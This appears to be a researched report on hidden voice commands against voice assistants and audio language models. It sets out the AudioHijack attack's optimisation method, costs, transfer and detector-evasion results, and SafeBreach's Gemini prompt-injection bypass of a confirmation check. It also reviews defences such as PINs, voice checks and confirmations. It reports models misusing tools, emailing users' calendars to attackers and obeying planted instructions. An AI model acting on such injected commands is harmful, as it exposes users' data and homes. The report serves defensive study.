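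For sound, that is a very small change. A one-second clip has 16,000 samples, so the added noise has a total size of about σ · √16,000, or 126σ. The guarantee therefore covers only changes at least about 35 decibels quieter than the noise. If the recogniser can tolerate noise 20 decibels below the speech, the guarantee covers only changes at least about 55 decibels below the speech. Hidden commands that work over the air are often only about 10 decibels below the original sound, so the guarantee would not cover them. More noise extends the guarantee but makes ordinary speech harder to recognise.

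Proving a 99% majority is also slow, because even if every noisy copy gave the same answer, the system would need about 300 copies to show with 95% confidence that p is at least 99%. With a speech recogniser, the copies may also produce many slightly different sentences, none of which has a majority. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) adapts the method to transcripts. An assistant could also take the vote on the action, such as whether to unlock the door, since several wordings can lead to the same action.

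*Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) explains that the guarantee depends on whether the system adds noise to the waveform or to the features. A vendor that promised protection against perturbations up to a certain size would have to say whether it measured that size in the waveform or in the features.

### Does only adversarial training remove the weakness?

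Zheng and colleagues describe adversarial training as one of the most effective defences for image recognition, and Nafez and colleagues call adversarial fine-tuning the most effective baseline defence. Even so, the feature attack shows that much of the weakness can remain after such training.

Methods other than adversarial training can also make attacks harder. Dompteur, which Eisenhofer and colleagues trained without any attack sounds, stopped all 50 attacks on speech at its strictest setting and lost only about 2 percentage points of accuracy. This result is stronger evidence than the result from the ten NI-Occam sounds, although the two Kaldi models had different training data.

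*Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) avoids retraining by switching the recogniser randomly between number formats that round its calculations differently. Ordinary transcripts rarely change, and Whisper's word error rate on clean recordings stayed at 2.03%. An adversarial example that only narrowly fools the model may fail in a format the attacker didn't optimise it for. An attacker who knows about the switching can optimise for all the formats together, so Pizarro and colleagues add a second detector to force the attacker to make a louder change to the audio. The method exploits the fragility of existing attacks but doesn't fix the model's weaknesses.

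In their 2022 study of systems that identify speakers, Chen and colleagues added a transformation of the sound's features to adversarial training. This increased accuracy by 13.62% compared with adversarial training alone, and attacks took about 100 times as much effort, even when the attacker knew everything about the system. Other transformations didn't necessarily improve on adversarial training alone.

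Audio language models have a similar trade-off, although the evidence concerns defences other than adversarial training. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports tests on ten open models with spoken requests that they should refuse. The models refused 17.1% of harmless requests with no defence, 46.1% with a defensive prompt and 30.7% with a separate guard. For an attack that varied the sound of a request, one defence cut the success rate from 45.8% to 9.8%, while the other cut it only to 44.1%.

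Some hidden commands also exploit other parts of the system. In their 2021 survey, Chen and colleagues sort attacks by the stage they target, such as the microphone, feature extraction or the neural network, and note that a defence for one stage may not work at another. Adversarial training changes only the network, so it doesn't stop ultrasonic commands, which reach the network as nearly ordinary speech. Heavily distorted speech is harder to handle because developers must decide how to label it. If they label it as noise, the recogniser may also reject people with unclear speech.

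### What a convincing test would have to show

Testers of adversarial training should give attackers the finished model, or at least let them query it, and have them make new sounds. The attackers should know how the developers trained the model. They should aim for specific commands and try methods left out of the training, including changes to speech features, distorted speech and songs optimised on several models. The testers should then play the strongest sounds through a loudspeaker in several rooms.

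Researchers should compare the adversarially trained model with one that received the same amount of extra training on ordinary speech. They should report how many genuine commands each model misses, including those from people with unfamiliar accents or quiet voices, because a large loss for a small group may barely change the average error rate. They should also report how many queries each new attack took and how often listeners noticed the command. If attackers can still make equally quiet commands with the same number of queries, adversarial training has only stopped the old recordings from working.

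In 2021, Zheng and colleagues guessed that providers might be unwilling to adopt adversarial training because of its cost and the loss of accuracy. Their guess doesn't establish how Amazon, Apple or Google trains its assistant's recogniser today. The smaller accuracy losses in the 2026 tests make adoption more plausible than it was in 2021. If a vendor says it trains on attacks, customers would also need to know which kinds and sizes of change it used and how the model performed against attacks it wasn't trained on.

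## When an update replaces the recogniser with an audio language model

Adversarial training keeps the recogniser, but a vendor can also replace it with an audio language model, which takes in sound directly and decides what to do without first producing a transcript. This update would probably break most recordings that an attacker had fitted closely to the old recogniser. But audio language models are also vulnerable. In 2026, researchers used altered sounds to steer the replies of 13 open models, usually without knowing what the user would ask.

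### From three models to one

Voice assistants have usually chained several models together. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon debuts new Amazon Nova Sonic voice model* (2025) describes a chain in which a recogniser transcribes the speech, a large language model writes a response to the transcript, and a speech synthesiser reads the response aloud. Each step adds delay, and the transcript leaves out the speaker's tone and any background sounds.

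An audio language model combines the first two steps, and sometimes all three. Its encoder turns the sound into a series of vectors (lists of numbers), and an adapter converts them into the form the language model uses for text. The language model then processes these vectors together with the rest of its input, such as the vendor's instructions, a list of available tools and the conversation so far. It generates a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the reply contains a correctly formatted tool call, ordinary software carries it out, for example by searching the web or sending an email.

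An assistant can also use a language model but transcribe the request first. In that case an attacker can still target the recogniser, and the language model will receive the false transcript as if the owner had spoken it.

### What the household assistants use in late 2026

In April 2025, Amazon announced Nova Sonic, which it describes as a single model for understanding and generating speech. SiliconANGLE reported that Amazon was already using components of it in Alexa+, and VentureBeat identified one of them as a speech encoder. Amazon says Alexa+ routes each request to one of several models, including Amazon Nova and Anthropic's Claude. It is unclear from these accounts whether the chosen model receives sound, the encoder's output or a transcript. Amazon doesn't appear to have published anything more recent about this, so outsiders can't be sure how Alexa+ processes a spoken request today.

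Google's *Gemini for Home* announced that Gemini is replacing Google Assistant on the company's smart speakers and displays. The new assistant works on all Google Home and Nest models released since 2016, although older devices support most but not all features, according to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*. Google has been more open about Gemini Live, its mode for continuous conversation. Xu and Sainath's *Improved Gemini audio models for powerful voice interactions* announced that a "native audio" version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, with better tool use, had started rolling out in Gemini Live.

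But Google still builds transcription models. In August 2026 it released a new one, which Google's *Intelligent transcription with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe* recommends for building voice agents, among other uses. Android Authority's *Google rolls out Gemini 3.5 Transcribe to improve real-time dialogue* (2026) reports that the model is also coming to Gemini Live, though Google's own announcement doesn't list that product. These sources don't establish which model handles an ordinary "Hey Google" request on a Nest speaker.

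Apple (2026) announced a rebuilt Siri in June and promised users a beta later in the year. One of the models behind its new AI features, AFM 3 Core Advanced, runs on Apple's more powerful devices and can process audio, but the uses Apple describes are dictation and more expressive voices. Apple hasn't disclosed whether any of its language models receives Siri requests as sound. Its privacy notice, *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, states only that a user's audio goes to Apple's servers unless Siri's settings indicate that the device processes it.

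Gemini Live is therefore the clearest example of an audio language model in a mass-market assistant. None of the three vendors makes clear whether such a model also handles everyday requests to a smart speaker. They may also send different requests to different models, in which case a recording could work during a long conversation but not as a one-off command, or the other way round.

Google's new transcription model replaces an older one called Chirp 3, and the date of the change is public. Vendors rarely give researchers a public date for a major change. Anyone who had tested hidden commands on Chirp 3 could play the same files to the new model and measure how many still worked.

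### A steered reply instead of a false transcript

An attacker targeting a recogniser wants a false transcript. An audio language model may not produce a transcript, so the attacker tries to control its reply instead. The attacker wants the reply M(x′, c) to begin with a chosen text r, such as a false statement or a tool call. Here x′ is the altered sound and c is everything else in the model's input.

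This is harder in one respect, because c includes the user's request, which the attacker can't see in advance. A sound that works when the user asks for a summary may fail when the user asks for a translation. The task is easier in another respect, because the attacker no longer needs an exact sentence for another program to interpret. Many differently worded replies can mislead the user, and a tool call only has to name the right tool and supply valid details.

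Security researchers call this prompt injection, where an attacker plants an instruction in material that the model should only process as data. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the attacker is usually the user and wants the model to produce content that its developer has forbidden. *Now You Hear Me* (2026), for example, studies spoken requests designed to get harmful answers, and these requests don't need to be hidden from anyone.

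*When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) describes an attack that is closer to a hidden command. It slightly alters harmless recordings, such as a question about the weather, so that a model gives a harmful answer. The average success rate was between 60% and 78% across two sets of tests and five models. But the tests measured whether the models produced harmful text, which is a poor guide to whether a stranger's sound can make someone's assistant send an email.

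### How AudioHijack works

In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe an attack called AudioHijack. The attacker alters a recording before a user receives it and gives it to an assistant, perhaps to identify a song or summarise a meeting. The attacker has white-box access to the assistant's model, or to a closely related one, but doesn't know what the user will ask.

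The attack optimises the sound of a recording so that the model itself writes the instruction at the start of its reply. Once the model has written that it will download a file, it tends to continue by calling the download tool. Mixing a spoken instruction into the recording would be simpler, but the user might hear it, and some models don't follow spoken instructions.

In outline, they look for the altered sound x′ that will

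minimise average over c of L(M(x′, c), r) + α · E(x′) + β · A(x′).

L is the loss from Carlini and Wagner's attack, applied to the reply r. The program averages L over a set of sample requests, much as earlier attackers averaged over simulated rooms. E penalises audible changes, and A penalises sounds that receive too little of the model's attention. The constants α and β set the balance among the three terms.

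"Attention" here means the weights a language model assigns to the earlier parts of its input each time it chooses a token. Parts with more weight have more influence on the choice. The researchers noticed that in their failed attacks, weight had shifted from the altered sound to the user's request. The term A therefore rises when the weight on the altered sound falls below a set level. In a test on one model, sounds optimised for a single request succeeded with new requests 18% to 65% of the time, depending on the misbehaviour. Sounds optimised for many requests succeeded more than 77% of the time, and the attention term usually raised that rate further.

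Some audio language models add another obstacle by replacing each vector from the encoder with the nearest entry in a fixed list, which turns the sound into a string of audio tokens. A tiny change to the sound usually leaves the nearest entry the same, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker how to adjust the sound. AudioHijack avoids this problem by using the real entries to compute the reply and a weighted blend of nearby entries to compute the gradient.

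The attack disguises its changes as echoes. It convolves each short stretch of the recording with a separate adjustable pattern, which starts as the response of a real room. The listener should hear slight room echo, without the hiss that added noise often produces.

They report a signal-to-noise ratio of about 29 to 30 decibels, comparing the altered clip with its difference from the original. But that "original" already has a natural echo added, so the ratio leaves out the echo. They base their claim that the changes are imperceptible on computed measures of sound quality, not on tests with human listeners, and the 2016 phone tests showed how far researchers' expectations can differ from what people hear.

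### Results on 13 open models

The 13 models had between 2 and 9 billion parameters and included Qwen2-Audio, Kimi-Audio, Google's Gemma-3n and Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal. For each model and each target reply, the researchers altered a 15-second clip and tested it with 100 requests they hadn't used in the optimisation. They tried to make the models claim they couldn't hear the audio, refuse harmless requests, spread false information, pass on a malicious link, adopt a different persona, or misuse a tool.

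Average success rates ranged from 79% to 96%, counting an attack as successful only when the model misbehaved. The lowest and highest averages both come from the tests of tool misuse, which covered three models. The other five misbehaviours were tested on all 13 models and had average success rates between 84% and 94%.

The tools were a web search, a file download, a calendar and an email program. The 96% is the average for making a model run a particular search. The 79% is the average for making it look up the user's calendar and email the entries to the attacker. Ultravox-v5 did this in 95% of trials, Phi-4-Multimodal in 83% and Voxtral-Mini in 59%, partly because Voxtral-Mini often prompted the user for confirmation before sending the email.

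Only SpeechGPT resisted the attacks well, and they still succeeded 15% to 42% of the time. It has 1,000 audio tokens, while two other models of the same type have more than 16,300 each. Chen and colleagues suggest that having fewer tokens gives an attacker fewer ways to adjust the sound. A vendor could in principle limit the number of tokens as a defence, but this would presumably also discard detail that helps the model understand speech.

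These results are strong across quite different designs, but the number of trials makes them look more precise than they are. The tests of the first five misbehaviours involved 13,000 trials, but apparently only about 130 recordings, each tried with 100 requests. The trials clearly show that a good recording works with many requests, but they give weaker evidence of how often an attacker's next recording would work.

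Longer clips worked better. In one model, they triggered each type of misbehaviour at least 63% of the time at 7.5 seconds and at least 75% at 10 seconds. Clips this long fit easily into a song or a meeting, but not into a short burst of sound aimed at a smart speaker.

The same audio file can also produce a tool call on one attempt and an ordinary answer on the next, because audio language models normally choose their words partly at random. When the researchers increased the randomness well beyond one model's usual setting, the attack still succeeded more than 60% of the time. Tool misuse declined faster than the other misbehaviours because a tool call needs exact formatting.

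### Half an hour on two graphics cards

AudioHijack makes no queries to the target while it searches for a sound, so its main cost is computing. It took 32 minutes on two 48 GB Nvidia L40 graphics cards to alter 15 seconds of a one-minute clip so that Gemma-3n, the smallest of the 13 models, would respond that the audio was empty. At an assumed rental price of $1 per card per hour, that comes to a little over $1. Attacking larger models would probably take longer.

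With a ten-minute clip, the same attack took 107 minutes, or about $3.60 at that price, and its success rate fell from 97% to 58%. The altered part made up a much smaller share of the model's input. Altering 30 seconds instead of 15 raised the rate to 89%.

Replacing recordings after updates would also be affordable. Remaking ten recordings for each of four small models every month would take about 512 hours of graphics-card time a year and cost roughly $510. TAINT's queries for the same schedule would cost $2,880. However, the attacker can remake the recordings only if the vendor publishes each new model or a closely related one. Otherwise, the attacker has to hope that the old recordings work on the new model.

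### When the language model changes but the encoder stays

Chen and colleagues' attack on commercial models resembles an update, though they didn't test one. For each misbehaviour, they chose 50 trials that had succeeded on their local copies and submitted the recordings to three models from Microsoft Azure and Mistral AI. They sent recordings made with the local Phi-4-Multimodal to Microsoft's commercial version. They sent those made with the local Voxtral-Mini to Mistral's commercial version and to Voxtral-Small, which has the same audio encoder but a different and much larger language model.

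| Misbehaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal (commercial) | Voxtral-Mini (commercial) | Voxtral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims it can't hear the audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses a harmless request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| Gives false information | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Passes on a malicious link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopts another persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuses a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |
| Average | 75% | 72% | 45% |

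The two commercial versions are like a minor update, because the model is nominally the same but the vendor may have changed it. The researchers also didn't know exactly how the vendor presented tools to the model. Voxtral-Small is like an update that keeps the encoder but replaces the language model. If these comparisons hold, a minor update leaves nearly three quarters of the successful attacks working, and a much larger one leaves almost half.

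The researchers kept only trials that had already succeeded, so the starting success rate is 100%. An attacker could realistically screen recordings in the same way, but the averages don't apply to unscreened recordings. Some of the losses may also not be caused by the change of model. If randomness in the model's replies means that a recording works on only 90% of runs, one in ten of its successful trials would fail when rerun on the same model. The researchers don't report rerunning the chosen trials locally, so we can't separate these failures from the effect of the new model.

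Even 45% is far higher than the rate in *The Faults in our ASRs*, where no sound optimised for a chosen phrase worked on another copy of the same recogniser. The shared encoder probably explains part of the difference, since Voxtral-Small converts the sound into much the same vectors as Voxtral-Mini. Optimising over many requests may also have given the sounds a larger margin. Nobody has tested how much each factor contributes.

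The malicious link's success rate fell most, from 52% on Voxtral-Mini to 14% on Voxtral-Small. A link works only if every token is right. If a link takes 20 tokens and the model gives each correct one a probability of 99%, it writes the whole link 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). If a new language model lowers that probability to 95%, the figure falls to 36%. A refusal can be worded in many ways, so small shifts in probability affect it less.

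An update that also replaced the encoder might break many more recordings. Chen and colleagues write that transfer between models "remains insufficient, especially across model families". But the attack worked well on 12 of the 13 models they tried, including models that use each of the three main ways of feeding sound to a language model. Switching between these designs would therefore break existing recordings, but attackers could make new ones, at least if they can obtain the new model.

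### The tests did not include a smart speaker

The claim that AudioHijack can take over smart speakers is a prediction. Chen and colleagues sent audio files to the commercial models through their programming interfaces and supplied the tools themselves. They did not use a loudspeaker, microphone or household device, and they did not test Alexa+, Gemini for Home or Siri. They leave tests on phones, smart speakers and complete products to future work. They reported the weakness to Microsoft and Mistral but don't describe any fix.

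Playing the sounds aloud could easily stop them from working. If a loudspeaker plays a clip at 70 decibels and the alteration is 29 decibels weaker, the alteration arrives at about 41 decibels, which is below the background noise of about 50 decibels in the *Devil's Whisper* rooms. The room would also add its own echoes to the artificial ones, and the optimisation didn't account for that. An attacker could include simulated rooms in the optimisation and make the alteration louder, as attackers of recognisers did, but listeners might then notice it.

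No playback test of AudioHijack appears to have been published. The nearest evidence is the small set of physical tests in *Piggybacking on Perception*, which used a different attack.

### How shared components could help an attacker

A hidden command reaches many homes more easily if many products share the same parts. Few companies train an audio language model from scratch because adapting an open one is much cheaper, and a company that adapts an open model may keep its original audio encoder. An attacker can download the same model and use it to develop a recording without sending suspicious queries to any of the companies.

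The Voxtral results are the best evidence that this could work, because a recording made on a small open model often steered a larger commercial one. The results don't show how many recordings worked on both commercial models. If the researchers sent the same tool-misuse trials to each, at least 6% (65% + 41% − 100%) and at most 41% succeeded on both. The researchers also tested only one pair of products that share an encoder, both from Mistral. A company that had retrained the encoder on its own customers' speech might be less vulnerable.

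No public evidence shows that the big household assistants share an encoder with an open model. Google publishes Gemma-3n, which AudioHijack successfully attacked, but hasn't disclosed whether Gemini for Home uses a similar encoder. Apple's collaboration with Google on its new models doesn't prove that Siri and Gemini process sound the same way either. The risk is clearer for smaller products, such as a company's telephone agent or an assistant run on someone's own computer.

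AudioHijack also spreads differently from a command played on television. The attacker could post an altered song or video online, but it would act only when someone gave it to an assistant, so even a video with a million views might never trigger the attack. No device has to be in range of a loudspeaker, and the attacker doesn't need a wake word because the user has already opened the conversation. An agent that fetches recordings from websites or messages by itself wouldn't need a user to supply them, and Chen and colleagues list such agents among the likely targets.

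### Detecting a steered reply

Chen and colleagues first added a warning to the model's instructions, with examples of harmless and malicious audio. This lowered the attack's success rate by less than 7 percentage points for most misbehaviours. They also asked the model to check whether its own reply matched the user's request, which caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of normal replies. This check was almost useless against attacks that made the model refuse a request or claim that it couldn't hear, because such replies don't look malicious.

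They also adapted WaveGuard, which compares a recogniser's output before and after a mild distortion of the sound. An audio language model can word a correct answer in many ways, so they compared the probabilities behind its replies instead of the text. They measured detection by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen clean recording. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was below 0.6 for all four distortions they tried.

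WaveGuard had worked far better on recognisers. The researchers suspect that mild distortions don't remove changes shaped like echoes, and that the model's probabilities are too unstable to be a good signal. A better way of comparing the two replies might improve the result. Hiding some of the audio tokens from the model worked better, with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.85, but when the detector was set so that its two error rates were equal, it still missed 21% to 36% of attacks and flagged the same share of harmless audio.

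The most successful detector measured the model's attention. AudioHijack works by drawing that attention towards the recording and away from the user's request, which leaves a recognisable pattern inside the model. A simple classifier trained on this pattern had a precision of 0.98 (98% of the recordings it flagged were attacks) and a recall of 0.93 (it flagged 93% of the attacks).

Precision depends on how common attacks are in the test. If half the recordings were attacks, these figures imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 1.9% of clean recordings. At that rate, a household that made 20 requests a day would get nearly three false alarms a week. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, only about one alarm in 200 would be genuine.

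The researchers then weakened the attention term in their own attack to avoid the detector. The detector's precision fell to 0.90 and its recall to 0.69, while the attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points. If an attack originally worked 80% of the time, and detection and success are independent, about 6% of attempts would both work and escape detection before the change (0.8 × 0.07), and about 22% after it (0.7 × 0.31). The detector still catches most attempts, but in this example the modified attack succeeds undetected nearly four times as often.

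A vendor could run this detector on its own models. A company that uses a model through an API usually can't, because it doesn't have access to the attention weights. The method would also need changes for a smart speaker. It compares attention on a recording with attention on a separate request from the user, but a smart speaker's microphone picks up the owner's voice and the attacker's sound in a single recording.

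## Limits on what a heard command may do

Even the best detector in the AudioHijack tests missed some attacks. A vendor can therefore limit what an assistant may do with a command it has wrongly accepted. The model still recognises "unlock the front door", but ordinary software around it asks for a code, contacts the owner's phone or refuses. These limits don't depend on how the attacker hid the command, and they can stay in place when the vendor replaces the recogniser. They protect only the actions the vendor or owner has chosen to cover, and most make the assistant slower to use.

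### Defences assessed in 2016

In 2016, Carlini and colleagues knew of no device that defended against hidden commands, so they assessed several possible defences. The simplest was for the device to beep, vibrate or flash a light whenever it accepts a command. In their listening tests, 69% of transcriptions captured the meaning of an ordinary request to turn on airplane mode, but only 24% did so for the distorted version, even though the paid listeners could replay it. Many owners would therefore realise that the noise was a command only because of the alert.

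An attacker could use a loud noise to drown out the beep a device makes after accepting a command, but that might startle people. Cancelling the beep with an opposing sound wave proved nearly impossible, even in a mathematical model that made the attacker's job much easier. The researchers expected most owners to get used to the beep and ignore it, as people do with other security warnings, though they didn't test this. Because the beep comes after the command is accepted, it helps only if somebody is there and can undo the action, which is possible with airplane mode but not with a sent message.

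A device can ask for confirmation before it acts. Carlini and colleagues pointed out that requiring a fixed spoken reply offers little protection, because the attacker can add a hidden "yes" to the recording. A random challenge is harder to answer in advance, so they considered audio CAPTCHAs, which are spoken puzzles meant to be easier for people than for computers. They took 50 puzzles from each of two services, cut them into pieces and sent the pieces to Google's recogniser. It perfectly solved more than two thirds of one set and more than half of the other.

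To get past a CAPTCHA on an assistant, the attacker would need a microphone near the device and a way to play the answer immediately. A CAPTCHA would therefore still stop a command recorded into a television programme. But owners would have to solve a puzzle that many people find difficult to use a device they bought for convenience.

The researchers also tested two checks on the sound itself. A classifier caught 99.8% of distorted commands and wrongly rejected 0.2% of normal ones, or about one a month in a household that gives 20 commands a day. It had not been trained on the commands they built with full knowledge of Sphinx, and it caught only 69.3% of those. The other check deleted a random 8% of the audio samples. The share of distorted sentences that Google transcribed correctly fell from 41.74% to 26.60%, while accuracy on normal speech fell by 1.06%. Deleting 20% stopped more attacks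 but lowered accuracy on normal speech by 14.35%. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker might design commands to get past both checks.

### Checking who is speaking

Speaker verification compares a voice with samples the owner has recorded. It should stop most commands in a stranger's or a synthetic voice, and is particularly useful against broadcasts, because one recording can't match every owner's voice.

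A voice check is weaker against an attacker who has chosen a victim and has recordings of them. Carlini and colleagues cited earlier work that imitated President George W. Bush's voice using as little as 10 minutes of his speech. They left open whether an attacker could build a distorted command that passes both the voice check and the recogniser. Ultrasound makes it easier to pass both, because the microphone recovers whatever speech the attacker put into the signal, which could be in a cloned voice.

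The main drawback for the owner is that the voice check can reject them, and they may turn it off if this happens often. Everyone in the household also has to record samples, and visitors can't use protected features at all.

On shared speakers, vendors use voice recognition mostly to protect personal information. Google prompts people to set up its version, Voice Match, when they first use a feature that needs it, such as saying "Hey Google" to Gemini. According to its guidance for Google Assistant devices, anyone whose voice isn't recognised counts as a guest and can't get personal results, such as the owner's calendar. If nobody has linked a voice and the person who set up the device allowed personal results, anyone can get them. Google also warns that someone with a similar voice might be able to send an email or view the calendar. Turning Voice Match off also turns off personal results,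 but the owner can turn them back on without it, according to Google's *Set up and manage Voice Match for your home or devices*.

Apple's HomePod can recognise up to six people, but other guests can still play music and set timers and alarms, according to Apple's *Set up voice recognition on HomePod or HomePod mini*. A hidden command that only sets an alarm for 3 a.m. would therefore not need to imitate a recognised user's voice.

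### Orders and spoken codes

According to Android Central's undated guide *How to stop Alexa from buying things*, a new Amazon Echo accepts spoken orders by default. In an older description from How-To Geek, Alexa states the price and asks for a yes or no before placing the order. That would give someone in the room a chance to refuse, but an attacker's recording could answer first.

The purchase is of limited use to a thief because Alexa sends orders to the account's default address, according to Amazon's *What Do I Need to Place Orders with Alexa?* The thief would have to collect the parcel from the victim's door. Most attackers could do little more than annoy the victim, who would have to cancel the order or return the goods.

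Owners who want the added protection of a four-digit spoken code have to turn it on, and Amazon's *Require a Voice Code for Purchases with Alexa* explains how. A random guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. In the earlier broadcast example, 15,000 devices out of a million carried out the command. If each also required a random four-digit code and the recording contained one guess, only one or two would carry it out. The number would be higher if many owners chose the same code and the recording used it.

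The code offers less protection against someone who can listen to the household, because the owner has to say it aloud with every order. An attacker who has taken over a microphone in the room can learn the code and put it in the next recording. Children and guests can learn it too.

Amazon also lets owners accept orders only from recognised voices. This setting does not cover Kindle books, Audible, Prime Video, Alexa skills (third-party voice applications) or Amazon Pay transactions, according to Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa*. An attacker who sold an e-book or a paid skill could in principle earn money from hidden orders for it without shipping anything, although Amazon could trace the payments.

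The last option, described in Amazon's *Turn Alexa Voice Purchasing On or Off*, is to turn off voice ordering for everyone. This stops hidden orders completely, and the owner loses only a feature they may never have used.

### Locks

Vendors are stricter about unlocking doors. The smart lock maker Tedee says Google requires a code of four to ten digits before Google Assistant will unlock one. Tedee gives the example of a caller who leaves a message telling a Google speaker to unlock the door, which an answering machine plays aloud near the speaker. The caller doesn't need to hide the command, because nobody is home, but would still need the code.

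Whether a device requires a PIN by default can depend on the accessory's maker. Homey, which makes a smart-home hub, tells owners in *Enable PIN Protected Devices for Google Assistant* to turn on PIN protection, set a code and select the devices it should cover. An owner who forgets to select the garage door may leave it unprotected.

Google's newer Gemini phone app doesn't unlock doors. Google says the app instead opens or links to the Google Home app, where the owner operates the lock. Gemini also can't complete any action on a security device that requires a PIN. These limits stop any hidden command aimed directly at the lock, even one in the owner's voice with the right code.

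Some owners miss being able to open doors by voice with a PIN. In *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN*, ElPell asked Google's support forum why Gemini on a Pixel Watch wouldn't open a garage door. A Google community specialist suggested switching back to Google Assistant, which still allowed it. In *Gemini stops ability to unlock locks*, Joe had been opening the door from the car with a PIN and was looking for another way to do it. Owners can also bypass the restriction by accident. If someone sets up an automation that unlocks the door whenever a smart plug switches on, a voice command that turns on the plug also unlocks the door.

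It is unclear whether the same rule applies to Google's speakers. They run Gemini for Home, which Google describes as a different assistant from the one in the phone app.

The rule also leaves many devices open to voice commands. Gemini can control heaters, thermostats, blinds and power outlets. Droid Life's *Now Everyone Can Control Smart Home Devices With Gemini App* reports that Gemini can control "non-sensitive" devices such as lights from a locked phone. The owner may have plugged an electric heater into an outlet that the vendor may consider harmless. Google tells people not to rely on Gemini for requests that could cause injury if they fail to start or stop, but the warning doesn't stop an attacker from making them.

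### Confirmation on another device

Requiring approval on the owner's iPhone should stop hidden commands of every kind, because a sound can't enter a passcode or pass a face scan. In *Using Siri to unlock doors* (2022), a HomePod owner complained that Siri recognised their voice but still made them unlock their iPhone before it would open the basement door. iMore's *How to set up HomePod for a multiple-person household* describes a related setting that requires authentication for "secure requests", such as reading the owner's notes, and leaves other personal requests available.

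Phone confirmation fails if the owner approves requests without reading them. It also means someone carrying shopping has to find their phone, which removes much of the reason for using a voice assistant. A vendor would probably reserve it for a few serious actions.

Apple uses a weaker check for messages. Siri on a HomePod asks whether to send a message and accepts a spoken yes or no, according to iDownloadBlog's *How to enable multi-user voice recognition on HomePod*. The HomePod also notifies the owner's iPhone or iPad after it completes a personal request, unless the owner has turned this off, according to Apple's *Set up voice recognition and Personal Requests*. Unlike a beep, the notice can reach an owner who is away from home, but it arrives after the message has been sent.

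### Permissions for tool calls

An audio language model can use several tools to fulfil one request, so a single false instruction can do more damage. The AudioHijack results suggest that confirmation helps. The table compares Chen and colleagues' success rates on three models for target replies that began with ordinary wording. They tested no other kind of reply for the task of emailing the user's calendar to the attacker.

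| Model | Web search | File download | Calendar, then email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultravox-v5 | 100% | 86% | 95% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 91% | 78% | 83% |
| Voxtral-Mini | 91% | 89% | 59% |

Voxtral-Mini's low rate on the email task probably comes largely from its requests for confirmation. The attack planted its instruction in 89% of the model's replies, but the model then called the tools in only 63% of trials, and a few of those calls contained errors. The email task needed two tool calls, but that alone doesn't explain the low rate, because the other two models completed this task more often than the download task.

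The trials apparently ended at the question, so they don't show how users would have answered. At least 30% of all trials had a planted instruction but no completed attack. If 30% of trials had ended in a question and one user in five had said yes, the success rate would have risen from 59% to 65%.

Voxtral-Mini's question also seems to have been learned behavior, since Chen and colleagues mention no rule that required it. An attacker might find a sound that suppresses the question, and the vendor's next update might make it less frequent. A vendor can avoid both problems by requiring the owner's approval in the software that runs the tools. For example, the email program could block emails to a new address until the owner approves that address on a screen, whatever the model writes.

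Restricting an assistant's permissions can also limit damage without confirmation prompts. An assistant that can read the calendar but can't send email can't leak appointments by email. The owner loses voice-controlled email, however, and an attacker can still misuse any tool the assistant still has.

Google already asks for confirmation before some actions. In an example from its *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), a user asks Gemini to delete all of Saturday's events, and Gemini lists them and waits for approval. The announcement also describes classifiers, then still being introduced, that look for and remove malicious instructions in emails and files before Gemini responds.

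### How an attacker obtained a false "yes"

A case involving Gemini shows how a confirmation can fail and how long a repair can take. Security researchers at SafeBreach attacked Gemini using text notifications instead of hidden sounds. Earlier, *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) had studied malicious instructions aimed at Gemini-powered assistants, including instructions placed in calendar invitations. Google responded by stopping such instructions from setting off a chain of tools, or from telling Gemini to wait for an innocent word such as "thanks" before acting.

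SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes how a researcher got around the new protection. An instruction in a WhatsApp, Slack or text message reached Gemini when the user asked it to read out notifications. When the instruction told Gemini to open a window once the user said "yes", Gemini refused every time. When the instruction instead made Gemini ask whether to open the window, and the user said "yes", the window opened. The researcher concluded that Google's check compared the user's last words with Gemini's last output to decide whether the user had agreed.

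The attack therefore made Gemini produce two questions. One was a request for permission to open the window, either in a language the user didn't speak or in a link that Gemini displayed but didn't read aloud. The other was a harmless question in English. When the user answered "yes" to the harmless question, the check counted it as permission to open the window.

With this method, SafeBreach opened windows, started a Zoom video stream from the victim's phone, stored a false name in Gemini's long-term memory and scheduled a daily reading of the victim's messages. The false name and the scheduled reading could outlast the conversation, and the name could also carry over to other devices on the same account.

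SafeBreach reported the problem on 17 August 2025. Google gave it high priority and confirmed on 14 November, 89 days later, that improvements to its content classifier had mitigated the attacks. Blocking the Burger King advertisement had taken less than three hours, but that fix only had to recognise one recording. The Hacker News (2026) notes that Google made the new fix on its servers, so users didn't have to update an app. Users could only control whether Gemini could read their notifications.

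The fix appears to have targeted the malicious messages. SafeBreach mentions no change to how Gemini decides that a user has agreed, and argues that fixes like this one are insufficient as long as one model receives both the user's words and the system's instructions. A classifier that looks for suspicious text in messages might not stop a hidden command, because the command may produce only ordinary text such as "open the window".

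Hidden sound could also answer a spoken confirmation request directly. Gemini's voice assistant opens the microphone automatically after it asks a question, so an attacker's loudspeaker could supply the "yes" without a wake word. Voice recognition might reject that "yes" if the assistant checked the answer separately. Requiring a tap on a screen that names the action would be safer, because the owner would see what they were approving and a sound couldn't press the button. But looking at a screen may be more dangerous than the attack for a driver who has asked Gemini to read messages aloud.
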